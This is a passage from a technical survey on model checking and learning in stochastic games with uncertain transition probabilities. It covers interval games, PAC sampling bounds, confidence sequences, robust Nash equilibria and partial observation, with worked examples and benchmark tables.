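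Since He and Parker's reduction turns an interval game into an ordinary concurrent game, the method should also work for interval games in which the goal is to reach or avoid a set of states. Grobelna and colleagues left an implementation in PRISM-games to future work. A sound stopping rule doesn't make the values converge faster, and in the worst case the number of rounds still grows doubly exponentially with the number of states. But many games are easier, and in those the rule lets the checker detect when its values are already close enough.

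### Goals about the whole run

He and Parker's algorithm covers reaching a target and collecting rewards, either up to a time limit or until the target is reached. Engineers often need to check other goals, such as that a drone keeps returning to its base and never enters a forbidden zone. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such goals, and Bahmani and colleagues show how to check them in interval MDPs, where nature is the agent's only opponent.

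The usual approach translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and tracks progress towards the goal. The checker then combines the automaton with the model and solves the combined system. Many compact automata have to guess how the run will continue, for instance that the drone will stay in the target area from now on. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can delay the guess until the run has entered a group of states that it will not leave.

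Bahmani and colleagues prove that automata designed for ordinary MDPs still work if the interval for every possible transition excludes 0. The groups of states in which a run can stay forever are then the same in every model. The checker finds the groups in which the agent can meet the goal with certainty, and the remaining problem is to reach one of them.

If a transition's probability interval includes 0, nature can remove the transition and restore it later, so an automaton's guess about the future that looked safe may turn out wrong. The checker then needs automata that can make every choice based only on the past, whatever nature does next, and these can be exponentially larger.

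Reducing the problem to reaching a safe group can also give the wrong answer. In one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, the agent wins with probability 2/3 by always choosing an action after which nature may send it back to the same state. Nature loses if it does this forever, so it must eventually let the agent move on. But the agent can guarantee only a 1/3 probability of reaching a state from which it is certain to win.

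Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data naturally avoid zeros, since every observed transition gets a positive probability. Such a model still omits possible transitions that have not yet been observed, so the faster method, like the error bounds for goals without a time limit, assumes that the support is known.

They offer two algorithms for models whose intervals exclude 0. The first uses value iteration from below and above, and multiplies the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in every round so they cannot get stuck. With a factor of 0.99, an upper value stuck at 1 would fall below 0.1 after about 230 rounds. The reported value never exceeds the true one and comes as close as desired if the factor is close enough to 1. But the theorem does not give the factor needed for a given accuracy, so the user has no numerical bound on the error when the lower and upper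 values meet.

The second algorithm avoids this problem by improving nature's choices step by step. It starts with any allowed probabilities and solves the resulting ordinary MDP with a linear program. It then uses the greedy method to find the probabilities that are worst for the computed values, and repeats both steps until the values stop falling. In exact arithmetic, this gives the exact answer. On a model with 1,600 states, it settled after about five repetitions. Both algorithms handled models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

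Extending this to several agents is still an open problem. He and Parker list more general temporal goals for concurrent interval games as future work. For these goals, the checker would also have to handle randomised strategies and nested end components.

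## Sampling a game until the answer is precise enough

The methods described so far collect all the data before analysing it. An engineer with a simulator or a test track can instead alternate between sampling and analysis, and stop once the answer is precise enough. They can also direct the samples to the parts of the game that affect the answer. Ashok and colleagues published the first such algorithm for stochastic games that gives a PAC guarantee when there is no time limit on reaching the target. It handles turn-based games. For concurrent games, He and Parker use a similar loop to learn equilibria between self-interested agents.

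### Closing in on the value from both sides

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state it has encountered. Both bounds are 1 in a target state, and in every other state the lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. Each round has a sampling phase and a calculation phase.

In the sampling phase, the program simulates runs from the initial state, 10,000 per round in the published experiments. The program picks the action with the highest upper bound when the coalition moves, and the action with the lowest lower bound when the opponent moves. An action can have a high upper bound because it is good or because there is little data on it, and more samples are useful in both cases. Actions that are clearly bad get few samples.

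In the calculation phase, the program computes a safe lower limit for each transition probability, p⁻(s′) = max(0, k/n − c), where c is the Hoeffding width. These limits add up to less than 1. The remaining probability could belong to any next state, perhaps one that has never occurred, so the lower bound L counts it as failure and the upper bound U counts it as success:

L(s, a) = Σ p⁻(s′) · L(s′)

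U(s, a) = Σ p⁻(s′) · U(s′) + 1 − Σ p⁻(s′)

A state where the coalition moves gets the largest of its actions' bounds, and a state where the opponent moves gets the smallest. The program repeats these updates over all the states seen so far. If the bounds at the initial state are still more than ε apart, the program starts the next sampling phase, using the new bounds to guide it.

In the earlier example, an action leads to the target or a dead end with probability 0.5 each, and one success in five samples gave safe limits of 0 for the target and 0.32 for the dead end. At this confidence, the lower bound on the action's value stays at 0, but the upper bound falls to 0 · 1 + 0.32 · 0 + 0.68 = 0.68. After 500 samples, half of them successes, the bounds are 0.45 and 0.55.

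Each round gets half the error probability of the round before, so the total never exceeds δ. The user can therefore stop the program after any round and still have an interval with the stated confidence. Ashok and colleagues prove that the interval eventually becomes as narrow as desired, but only for a variant with slightly wider confidence intervals and an impractically large number of simulations. They leave open whether the algorithm as published always converges.

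### Loops and the smallest possible probability

The example assumed that the dead end has value 0. A program that can only sample has to establish this from its runs. The runs show the game returning repeatedly to the same state, but this would also happen if there were an exit that no run had taken yet. The simulation also needs a rule for stopping runs, since a run in a dead end never finishes.

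Ashok and colleagues solve both problems with one extra piece of information, a number p_min that no non-zero transition probability in the game falls below. If an action had an exit from the loop, each try would take that exit with probability at least p_min. The chance of missing it n times in a row is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Requiring this to be no larger than δ_T gives

n ≥ ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min)

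With p_min = 1/3 and δ_T = 0.1, six tries are enough, but more realistic values require many more. Suppose p_min is 0.01, so that an action can have up to 100 next states, and the program has found 50 state-action pairs. Dividing a round's error probability of 0.05 over the 5,000 possible transitions gives δ_T = 0.00001, which raises n to 1,146. With the same δ_T and p_min = 0.001, n would be about 11,500. Every action that keeps the game in the loop needs this many samples, including actions in states that the simulation rarely visits. The program adds up the counts from all simulations, so it does not have to start counting again in each run.

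Once there is enough evidence that a group of states has no exit and contains no target, the program sets their upper bounds to 0. If the players could leave the group but may not want to, the upper bounds can get stuck, as in the slippery snowball game. The program then lowers them to the upper bound of the coalition's best exit. Lowering them before finding every exit might make them too low, so the program first applies the same test with p_min.

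The guarantee depends on p_min being right. If an exit has probability 0.001 but the engineer entered p_min = 0.01, the program stops after 1,146 tries, and the chance that it has missed the exit is about 32% instead of 0.001%. p_min cannot be established from the data, because no finite sample rules out a rarer transition. For a single agent, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that starts with guesses for such parameters and keeps refining them, reaching an optimal strategy in the limit. But the current guess may be wrong at any given moment, so the method does not replace a known p_min in a safety case.

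### Black box and grey box

Ashok and colleagues call a game a black box if the program has access only to the initial state, the available actions, the player who moves in each state, samples of the next state, and p_min. In a grey box, the program also has the number of possible next states for each action. Once that many different next states have appeared in an action's samples, the program can rule out unseen transitions without p_min.

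The bounds also improve, because the unassigned probability must belong to one of the known next states. The program can therefore multiply it by the lowest or highest of those states' bounds instead of by 0 or 1. For example, an attempt that succeeds half the time and otherwise repeats has a true value of 1. After 500 samples, the safe lower limit on the probability of each outcome is about 0.45. In the black box, the remaining probability of almost 0.1 counts as lost in every step, so the lower bound on the value settles at 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82. In the grey box, that probability leads at worst to another attempt, so the lower bound approaches 1.

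After 30 minutes, the distances between the bounds in the game benchmarks were:

| Game and goal | States | True value | Black box | Grey box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree on one option (cdmsn) | 1,240 | 1 | 0.8588 | 0 |
| Cloud service is eventually deployed (cloud-5) | 8,842 | 0.9999 | 0.0487 | 0.00031 |
| Player 1 deviates in an energy-sharing scheme (mdsm) | 62,245 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.09625 |
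| Player 2 deviates in the same scheme (mdsm) | 62,245 | 0 | 1 | 0.00055 |
| Team completes its task (team-form-3) | 12,476 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A distance of 1 means that the run gave no information about the value. In the last three rows, the black-box version did not finish its first sampling phase. Ashok and colleagues name rarely visited parts of large loops as the next bottleneck.

All five true values are close to 0 or 1, where knowledge of the graph helps most. The table therefore gives little evidence about games with values in between. The single-agent benchmarks are more informative. On four of them, with values between 0.1 and 0.56, the grey-box version reached a precision of 0.01 or better. A small model can still be difficult. On a Markov chain with 41 states and a true value of 0.7, the grey-box interval after 30 minutes was 0.11 to 0.99.

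The precisions may also be somewhat overstated. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original code did not divide the error probability properly. Correct intervals would presumably be wider, but the results of exactly 0 in the grey box come from the graph's structure and should not change much.

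Which kind of knowledge is easier to obtain depends on the system. Chemists often have bounds on reaction rates, which give a p_min. Engineers may be able to list every way a component can fail but have no lower bound on the probabilities, which fits the grey box better. Kueffner and colleagues also describe how to turn a black box into a grey box by allocating part of the allowed error probability to finding the support. The support can be taken as complete once the lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of the next states seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, because any other next state would have a probability below p_min. With neither p_min nor the support, a PAC guarantee without a time limit is impossible.

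### An opponent who takes part in the sampling

During sampling, the program chooses the opponent's actions as well as the coalition's. This is easy in a simulator, but a real opponent would have to play the chosen actions while the program collects data.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) show in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the opponent moves first and one of its actions takes the game straight to the coalition's target. An opponent playing to win would never choose that action, but during learning it can choose it every time. The game then ends at once, and the coalition never observes what follows the other actions.

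In Ashok and colleagues' algorithm, an action without samples keeps a lower bound of 0, so the coalition's guarantee in the opponent's state stays at 0. This bound is useless, as it is when a log has a gap, but it is still correct if the program has the full list of available actions.

### Looking at the data more than once

A program that samples until the answer is precise enough cannot rely on confidence intervals designed for a fixed number of samples, because each check of the data is another chance for the interval to be wrong. If an interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true value at any single check, the chance that this happens at least once in ten equally spaced checks is about 19%.

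Although the program discards every interval but the last, the others still matter because the data decide which interval is the last. Kueffner and colleagues construct a single-agent example in which the first step succeeds with probability p and the second step always reaches the target. Suppose the sampling strategy hardly ever tries the second step, so the interval for that step's success probability remains 0 to 1. The value then lies between 0 and the upper end of the interval for p, and the program stops when that upper end falls below ε. If ε equals p, the program stops exactly when its interval no longer contains the true value.

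This eventually happens with probability 1. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the random swings of an average shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n, so they eventually exceed any interval whose width shrinks at that rate. According to Kueffner and colleagues, most earlier work on sampling MDPs in rounds used the full error probability in every round, which invalidates its correctness proofs. The exception they name is Ashok and colleagues' method, which halves the error probability each round.

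The error has probably done little harm in practice. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which tools based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail. At p = 0.5, a Hoeffding interval with a nominal 5% error rate excludes the true value only about 0.7% of the time, so even after seven checks the total error probability is below 5%. Clopper–Pearson intervals are much less conservative, so the error matters more as tools adopt tighter intervals.

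Halving the error probability allotted to each successive check is a valid correction, but it can limit the precision. If the program checks the interval after every 100 samples, the Hoeffding interval never becomes narrower than about ±0.059, however long the sampling continues. To avoid this limit, the number of samples between checks has to grow, or the error probability allotted to each check has to shrink more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th check.

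A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true value. The program can therefore check the result after every sample, rather than only at sample sizes fixed in advance, and stop after any of them.

We can build such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against a candidate value q for the probability of success. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and forecasts each outcome from the earlier ones, for example with a success probability of (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). Each sample multiplies the capital by the forecast probability of the observed outcome divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The sequence therefore excludes q once the capital exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining values form an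 interval.

For the river's 50 improvements in 100 steps and δ = 0.05, this interval runs from 0.345 to 0.655. The Clopper–Pearson interval, 0.398 to 0.602, is narrower but valid only if the number of steps was fixed in advance. Dividing the error probability over all possible sample counts, as He and Parker do, gives a wider interval of 0.246 to 0.754.

Kueffner and colleagues also apply the test to all next states of an action together. This bounds the action's value directly, without a separate interval for each transition. They compared 20 methods on MDPs with known support and measured how many times more samples each method needed than the best method for the same model. Some of the geometric averages were:

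| Method | Samples relative to the best |
|---|---|
| Test of the action's value | 1.3 |
| Betting against single transition probabilities | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson at fixed looks, bounds updated during sampling | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson in separate rounds, shares proportional to 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding in separate rounds, error probability halved | 22 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method, reimplemented | 50 |

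The reported average of 50 times fewer samples comes from the last row, which compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The value test alone reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 38. Much of the gain comes from sources other than confidence sequences. Clopper–Pearson intervals in ordinary rounds already need about eight times fewer samples than the 2019 method. Updating the bounds during sampling lets each simulated run use the latest information, and with this change even fixed looks come close to the best result. The 2019 method also takes very large batches, starting from a base of 100,000 runs, which is wasteful on easy models.

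All of these experiments have a single agent. The statistical method should apply unchanged to turn-based games, because a confidence sequence for one action does not depend on which player chose it. The size of the saving may differ, though, because in a game the samples must also cover the opponent's good replies.

### Two learners with separate information

Ashok and colleagues' program controls both players and pools all their data. Asadi and colleagues drop both assumptions for turn-based games. Each player runs its own algorithm and sees the current state only on its own turn. Both players know whose turn it is and whether the game has reached the target. They still have to cooperate during learning by following their prescribed algorithms.

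A player with so little information cannot estimate transition probabilities, because it often does not see the next state. The algorithms limit the number of steps and work backwards from the last one. For each state and step, the player tries its actions repeatedly, with later behaviour held fixed, and keeps one that is close to the best. The algorithms treat pairs of state and step with too few visits as additional targets, which gives both players a reason to explore them. A player that finds nothing new proposes to stop, and learning ends once both players propose this in the same stage.

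If the step limit is too short, the wrong action can look better. For example, an opponent trying to avoid the target may have two choices. It can take an action that reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the game, or it can wait, which reaches the target with probability 0.001 per step. With unlimited time, waiting always leads to the target, so the opponent should take the first action. With a limit of 100 steps, waiting reaches the target with a probability of only about 0.1, so it wrongly looks better.

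Asadi and colleagues therefore assume a known bound, D, on what they call the expected conditional distance. For each opponent strategy, they consider the coalition's best responses and take the smallest average number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it. The expected conditional distance is the largest of these averages over all opponent strategies. A limit of 2(D + 1)/ε steps then changes the value by at most ε/2. In the small game D is 1,001, so ε = 0.1 requires about 20,000 steps.

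The number of samples is polynomial in the number of states and actions, D and 1/ε, whereas the 2019 paper gives no such bound. But the polynomial contains D⁷/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about a thousand. D is also hard to find. A known p_min implies only that D is at most (1/p_min) to the power of the number of states, which is ten billion for ten states and p_min = 0.1. The result shows that separate learners can succeed with private information, but the bound is far too large to use for planning an experiment.

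The output is a strategy for each player, without an interval for the value. An interval is easy to add by simulating the two strategies against each other to estimate the probability of reaching the target. If both strategies are within ε of optimal, that probability is within ε of the value.

### Learning without a model

Asadi and colleagues' algorithm is one of many model-free methods, which learn values or actions directly without storing transition counts. The main advantage of model-free methods is that they use less memory, because they store only a few numbers for each state and action, while model-based methods store a counter for every transition. The difference is negligible when actions have few possible next states, as in most verification benchmarks.

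Without the counts, guarantees require many more steps. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) revises a 2014 method that gives PAC upper and lower bounds for a single agent, and presents it mainly as proof that such bounds are possible. In the example where five samples lowered the upper bound to 0.68, the 2014 version needs more than a billion steps before its first update. For the cloud benchmark, Ashok and colleagues calculated a number of steps with more than 71,000 digits.

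Other model-free methods are designed to converge but give no PAC guarantee. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers turn-based games in which even the possible transitions are unknown. Its method translates the temporal goal into an automaton and gives the controller a small reward each time the automaton visits a state that it should visit infinitely often. When the discount factor is close enough to 1, the strategy with the highest guaranteed reward also has the highest guaranteed probability of meeting the goal. A standard learning rule for games finds this strategy if the players keep trying every action in every state. For goals that need a more complicated automaton, the method yields only a lower bound on that probability.

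This covers far more goals than reaching a target, but after any finite amount of learning nobody can say how good the current strategy is. An engineer can still use the method to find a strategy and then verify it separately. Once the coalition's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an MDP because only the opponent still has choices to make. If the coalition has to avoid a dangerous state, Kueffner and colleagues' confidence sequences can estimate the highest probability of reaching that state that the opponent can achieve, provided the support is known.

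## Equilibria among self-interested agents

A worst-case guarantee treats every agent outside the coalition as an opponent. The two companies on the river are not really opponents, since both may want clean water, though each would prefer that the other pay for it. For agents like these, one can ask which behaviour is stable, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

### Nash equilibria

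A profile consists of one strategy for each agent. It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching. In games with several states, He and Parker require this condition to hold from every state, including states that the agents would normally never reach.

Suppose that the water is normal, that high water in the next step is worth 1 to each company, and that treating waste costs a company 0.45. Let x be the probability of high water if only one company treats. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

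| | B treats | B discharges |
|---|---|---|
| A treats | 0.55, 0.55 | x − 0.45, x |
| A discharges | x, x − 0.45 | 0, 0 |

At the nominal value x = 0.5, treating gives a company a higher payoff whatever the other company does, so the only equilibrium is for both to treat. At x = 0.42, it is also an equilibrium for both to discharge, because a company that treats alone would lose 0.03. When a game has several equilibria, PRISM-games searches for the one with the highest total payoff, called the social-welfare optimum. Here, that is the equilibrium in which both companies treat, with a total payoff of 1.1.

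Games without a time limit may have no exact equilibrium. In the snowball game, for example, the player can always do slightly better by running with a smaller positive probability. Approximate equilibria are easier to find. According to He and Parker, every finite game has an ε-equilibrium for any ε > 0.

### Equilibria that hold in every possible model

The record of 50 improvements in 100 steps only shows that x lies between about 0.4 and 0.6. The equilibria without randomisation change within this range:

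| x | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | both treat; both discharge |
| 0.5 | both treat |
| 0.6 | exactly one company treats |

A robust equilibrium is a profile σ that is an equilibrium in every model in the uncertainty set. For every player i, every alternative strategy σᵢ′ and every allowed choice of probabilities P,

uᵢ(σ, P) ≥ uᵢ(σ with σᵢ′ in place of σᵢ, P)

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. A robust ε-equilibrium may fall short of this by ε.

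The river game has an equilibrium for every x but no robust equilibrium. As the table shows, no profile without randomisation is a robust equilibrium, and randomising does not help. If B treats with probability q, A gains q + x − 2qx − 0.45 by treating instead of discharging. A is willing to randomise only if this gain is 0, and for a robust equilibrium the gain must be 0 for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. But the gain is independent of x only at q = 0.5, where it is 0.05, so A would always treat.

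More data can solve the problem. The profile in which both companies treat is an equilibrium whenever x is at most 0.55, and about 400 recorded steps would establish that x is within this bound if half of them again showed an improvement. Accepting an approximate equilibrium also works, because with the present data neither company can gain more than about 0.05 by leaving this profile.

In He and Parker's example, only one player's choice matters. That player has two actions, each with its own unknown probability of success between 0.4 and 0.6. Whatever the player does, the other action may be better, so no robust equilibrium exists.

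The example also shows how demanding the definition is. If the other player wants this one to fail, the game is zero-sum. Every strategy then guarantees 0.4, so every strategy is optimal in the worst case, yet none is a robust equilibrium. He and Parker say that the two notions coincide in zero-sum games, but under their definition they do not always coincide. The robust value does not depend on this claim.

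### Computing a robust equilibrium

He and Parker's method of January 2026 handles two players, either of which can be a merged group. It extends their algorithm for opponents by letting nature minimise the players' total payoff. In every round, the program does the following for each state:

1. For each joint action, it finds the probabilities that make the players' expected total lowest, using the same greedy method as for opponents.
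2. It writes both players' payoffs under these probabilities into a table and lists the table's Nash equilibria.
3. For each equilibrium on the list, it calculates the most that either player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities. It removes the equilibrium if this gain exceeds ε.
4. It keeps the remaining equilibrium with the highest total.

If no equilibrium remains, the program stops without a result. The third step, the deviation filter, only has to consider deterministic deviations, because a randomised deviation never gains more than the best action it uses.

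The filter is needed because the probabilities that are worst for the total may not be the ones that tempt a player to deviate. A slight variant of an example by He and Parker shows the difference. The parameter p lies between 0.2 and 0.4:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 plays b | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both play b, the total is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2 and the payoffs are 0.4 and 0.8. Neither player would gain by switching to a, since player 1 would get 0.2 and player 2 would get 0.7. The total of 1.2 is also higher than the 1.0 from both playing a. But if the true value of p is 0.4, player 2 gets only 0.6 and would gain 0.1 by switching to a. The filter excludes this profile because it may be unstable, so the program returns the profile in which both play a instead of the one it would return without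 the filter.

The result guarantees the players' total but not each player's share. If both play b at p = 0.2, player 2 gets 0.8, although its own worst case is 0.6. An engineer responsible for one agent therefore has to calculate that agent's worst case separately.

The published formula for the filter also leaves out gains from reaching a better state later. To find the largest gain from deviating, He and Parker build a single-agent interval model in which the other player keeps its strategy and nature chooses transition probabilities in the deviator's favor. The reward in each state is the immediate gain from deviating there, which is correct only for a single step, as in the table above. In the game where each of two actions succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, deviating can gain 0.2, but the formula gives 0 because neither action earns anything immediately. If the software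 follows the published formula, it may keep profiles that are not robust equilibria.

### Run times with two objectives

He and Parker tested the method with the same assumed margins as in their zero-sum benchmarks. The values are sums over both players:

| Benchmark | States | Seconds, exact | Seconds, intervals | Total, exact | Total, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots reach their goals within 4 steps without a crash | 226 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
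| The same within 8 steps | 3,970 | 1.03 | 54.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| The same within 12 steps | 20,450 | 8.55 | 2,895.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Aloha users deliver messages before a deadline | 413,035 | 3.96 | 3,306.24 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Users share a radio channel (medium access) | 10,591 | 577.60 | 614.46 | 26.10 | 25.88 |
| The same with a larger model | 33,886 | 1,148.02 | 6,109.14 | 34.35 | 34.06 |

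The slowdown ranges from 6% to a factor of more than 800. The likely cause of the large slowdowns is the filter, which solves a separate model for each candidate equilibrium. The greedy step cannot explain them, because zero-sum games also use it and their run times at most roughly doubled. Medium access has more actions per player, so the exact version probably already spends most of its time listing equilibria. Within two hours, the program could handle games with about 0.4 million states, compared with over two million for zero-sum games.

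The robot totals are hard to interpret. An equilibrium gives each player at least what it can guarantee alone, because otherwise it would switch to the strategy that guarantees that amount. In He and Parker's zero-sum benchmark, which uses the same grid and time limit, one robot can guarantee itself 0.52, yet the total for both robots here is 0.49. Either the two benchmarks use different movement probabilities or one of the results is wrong.

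### Learning an equilibrium from samples

In September 2026, He and Parker combined robust equilibria with sampling. Their program controls both players while it collects data, and it is given the rewards and the set of transitions that have nonzero probability.

In each round, the program builds L1 confidence sets from the data so far. It then finds any joint actions that it has tried too rarely in some state. It treats both players as a single agent and computes the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching at least one of these actions. It simulates this strategy enough times to reach one almost certainly, then updates the confidence sets.

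Let B be the horizon-squared bound on how far a player's payoff can be from its estimate. Once B is at most ε/4, the program stops sampling and searches for the robust ε-equilibrium with the highest worst-case total. There are two possible outputs:

- **An approximate equilibrium.** A robust ε-equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium in every model in the set. It is therefore one in the true game too, provided the set contains the true model. If the true game has an exact equilibrium, the total is also within ε of the best exact equilibrium's total.
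- **A certificate that no exact equilibrium exists.** Suppose the true game had one. A player's payoff differs by at most 2B between two models in the set, so the gain from a deviation differs by at most 4B, which is no more than ε. The exact equilibrium would then be a robust ε-equilibrium, and a solver that never misses one would have found something.

He and Parker measure how close a profile is to equilibrium by its Nash margin, the smallest difference between what a player gets and what it would get after deviating. The margin is 0 for an exact equilibrium and negative for any other profile. In the river game at x = 0.6, it is −0.05 if both companies treat. The margin is never positive, because a player may "deviate" to the strategy it already has. He and Parker's guarantee on the total before sampling ends requires a margin of at least 4B − ε, so it applies only once B has fallen to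 ε/4.

The argument for the certificate proves more than He and Parker intend. If approximate equilibria exist for every ε > 0, the true game has a strategy profile in which no agent can gain more than ε − 4B by deviating. By the same reasoning, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating from it in any model in the set, so a complete solver would find a robust ε-equilibrium. The program could then issue the certificate only if 4B were exactly ε. When it issues one, either the solver has missed an approximate equilibrium or the game has none in memoryless strategies.

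### How many runs the algorithm needs

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of simulated runs is at most proportional to

R_max² · H⁴ · |S|² · |A| / (p_reach · ε²)

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, H the number of steps, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. The parameter p_reach is the probability with which the two players, acting together, can reach the hardest-to-reach joint action under the worst transition probabilities that the known support allows.

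This assumption can make p_reach tiny. If the players can reach a joint action only through a transition that may end the run instead, the worst-case p_reach is close to 0 even if the true chance of reaching the action is 0.5. With the implementation's minimum probability of 0.00001 for each possible transition, the bound would be 100,000 times higher than with p_reach = 1. In four of the six benchmarks, the program used only about 30 runs per round, the number its formula gives for p_reach = 1.

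The benchmarks are small games, each designed to test one difficulty. With ε = 0.1, some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Runs (millions) | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic Preferences | no exact memoryless equilibrium | about 80 | none | certificate in all ten repetitions |
| Delayed Coordination | players must cooperate in three states in a row | 184 | 3.24 | estimate 0.0016 too low |
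| Hide-or-Run, a version of the snowball game | no strategy achieves the value | 13 | 0.999 | player hides with probability 0.999 |
| Mixed NE | players must randomise | 43 | 1 | estimate 0.0031 too low |
| Safe vs. Risky | some actions depend more on the exact probabilities | 59 | 1 | estimate 0.0017 too low |
| Traffic Merge | players must coordinate for safety | 31 | 1 | estimate exact |

PRISM-games computed the true values using exact probabilities. These values are totals, except in Hide-or-Run and Traffic Merge, where they are what one player can guarantee. Whenever an exact equilibrium existed, the returned strategies achieved its full value in the true game. According to He and Parker, the certificate for Cyclic Preferences is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on the solver being complete.

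The number of runs is large for such small games. Safe vs. Risky has only four states and four joint actions. In variants with up to 60 states and 64 joint actions, the number of runs grew roughly as |S|^1.44 and |A|^0.89, somewhat more slowly than the bound allows. The largest experiment took about five hours per repetition.

Steering the players' actions saved the most samples where joint actions were hard to reach. With ε = 0.2, choosing actions at random took twice as many runs on Safe vs. Risky and 17 times as many on Delayed Coordination (730 million versus 43 million). Planning for the worst-case probabilities mattered less. A version that assumed the most favourable probabilities needed almost the same number of runs on all four games tested, though its estimate for Delayed Coordination was off by 0.06 on average.

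He and Parker also tracked which strategies the program would have returned if stopped earlier in one Delayed Coordination experiment, for a goal with a best possible total of 2. The strategies achieved 0 for about the first third of training, then 1 until shortly before the end, when the program found the cooperative equilibrium. An engineer who ran out of time at 90% of the planned samples could therefore have ended up with half the possible total.

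### A central learner and a known support

Central control of sampling suits a simulator better than it suits independent agents. In the river example, both companies would have to discharge their waste many times to measure the effect, even if neither gained from doing so. According to He and Parker, their equilibrium results would still apply if comparable confidence sets came from another source. Only the proof that sampling eventually covers every relevant joint action depends on central control.

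The known support matters for equilibria because a rare event can change what an agent prefers. Suppose merging early saves a vehicle a little time but causes a serious accident once in 100,000 attempts. If the accident is missing from the model, early merging may look like part of an equilibrium. He and Parker acknowledge that their method excludes such unseen transitions.

### Whether an equilibrium is enough

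An equilibrium is a weaker assurance than a guarantee against all opponents, because it assumes that the other agents follow their equilibrium strategies. In the river game with x between 0.4 and 0.6, company A earns 0.55 if both companies treat. If A treats but B discharges, A gets between −0.05 and 0.15. A can guarantee itself at most 0 regardless of what B does, and it does so by discharging.

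A robust equilibrium allows for errors in the transition probabilities but not in the agents' payoffs. If treating reduces B's payoff by 0.55 instead of 0.45 and x is 0.5, B gets 0.45 by treating alongside A and 0.5 by discharging, so it will discharge. With more than two agents, a profile can also be an equilibrium even if two of them would gain by deviating together.

One argument for equilibria is that a guarantee against all opponents can be too weak to guide a decision. If A knows only that it can guarantee 0, it cannot tell whether cooperation is worthwhile. He and Parker describe an equilibrium as a stable operating point. This stability is useful when the designers of different agents can agree on a profile but cannot force one another to keep to it, because none of them has a reason to break the agreement if the profile is an equilibrium.

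Engineers can also combine the two approaches by fixing their own agent's equilibrium strategy and computing its result against the worst behaviour of the others. For A, treating yields −0.05 in the worst case, so A risks losing 0.05 for the chance to earn 0.55 by relying on B. A company might well accept that risk, but if the possible loss is a collision, the agent's own strategy should meet the safety requirement whatever the others do, and the equilibrium can determine the remaining choices.

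## Agents that see only part of the state

So far, every agent has known the exact current state when choosing its action. In practice, a drone sees only what its sensors pick up, and a company may have only a rough measure of the river's water quality. In a model with partial observation, each agent has an observation function, which maps every state to what the agent sees. If two states produce the same observation, the agent must act the same way in both. The same actions must also be available in both, or the agent could tell the states apart by their available actions.

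Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms that look the same, each with probability 0.5. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and a wrong move leaves the robot where it is. Its probability of getting out is:

| Strategy | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the exit (needs to see which room it is) | 1 | 1 |
| Always go left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin every time | 0.5 | 1 |
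| Go left, then right (needs memory) | 0.5 | 1 |

The methods described so far would give a value of 1 even for a single attempt, because they choose the best action for each state separately. The robot cannot do this, since it must make the same choice in both rooms. It needs either memory or randomisation to reach the target, whereas a single agent with full observation never needs either.

### Unlimited memory

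An agent that remembers everything can base its choice on the whole sequence of observations, and can use it to calculate a belief, a probability for each state the system might be in. There can be infinitely many beliefs, so a checker cannot go through them one by one as it does with states.

Even when the transition probabilities are known exactly, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent that sees only part of the state can meet a goal with at least a given probability. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues point out in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* that this is true even for a single agent. Berthon and colleagues add that with several agents the problem is undecidable even if nothing happens by chance.

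Questions with a time limit remain answerable because there are only finitely many possible observation sequences. Without a time limit, a checker can still search for a strategy for a single agent trying to reach a target, by testing strategies with more and more memory. This search eventually finds a suitable strategy if the agent can exceed the required probability, but otherwise it may never end. To get an answer in every case, researchers limit the agents' memory in advance.

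### Agents without memory

The strictest limit is to allow only memoryless strategies, which depend on the present observation alone. The results for these strategies refer to classes of problems:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- **Δ₂ᴾ** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it may call a solver for NP problems.

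A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

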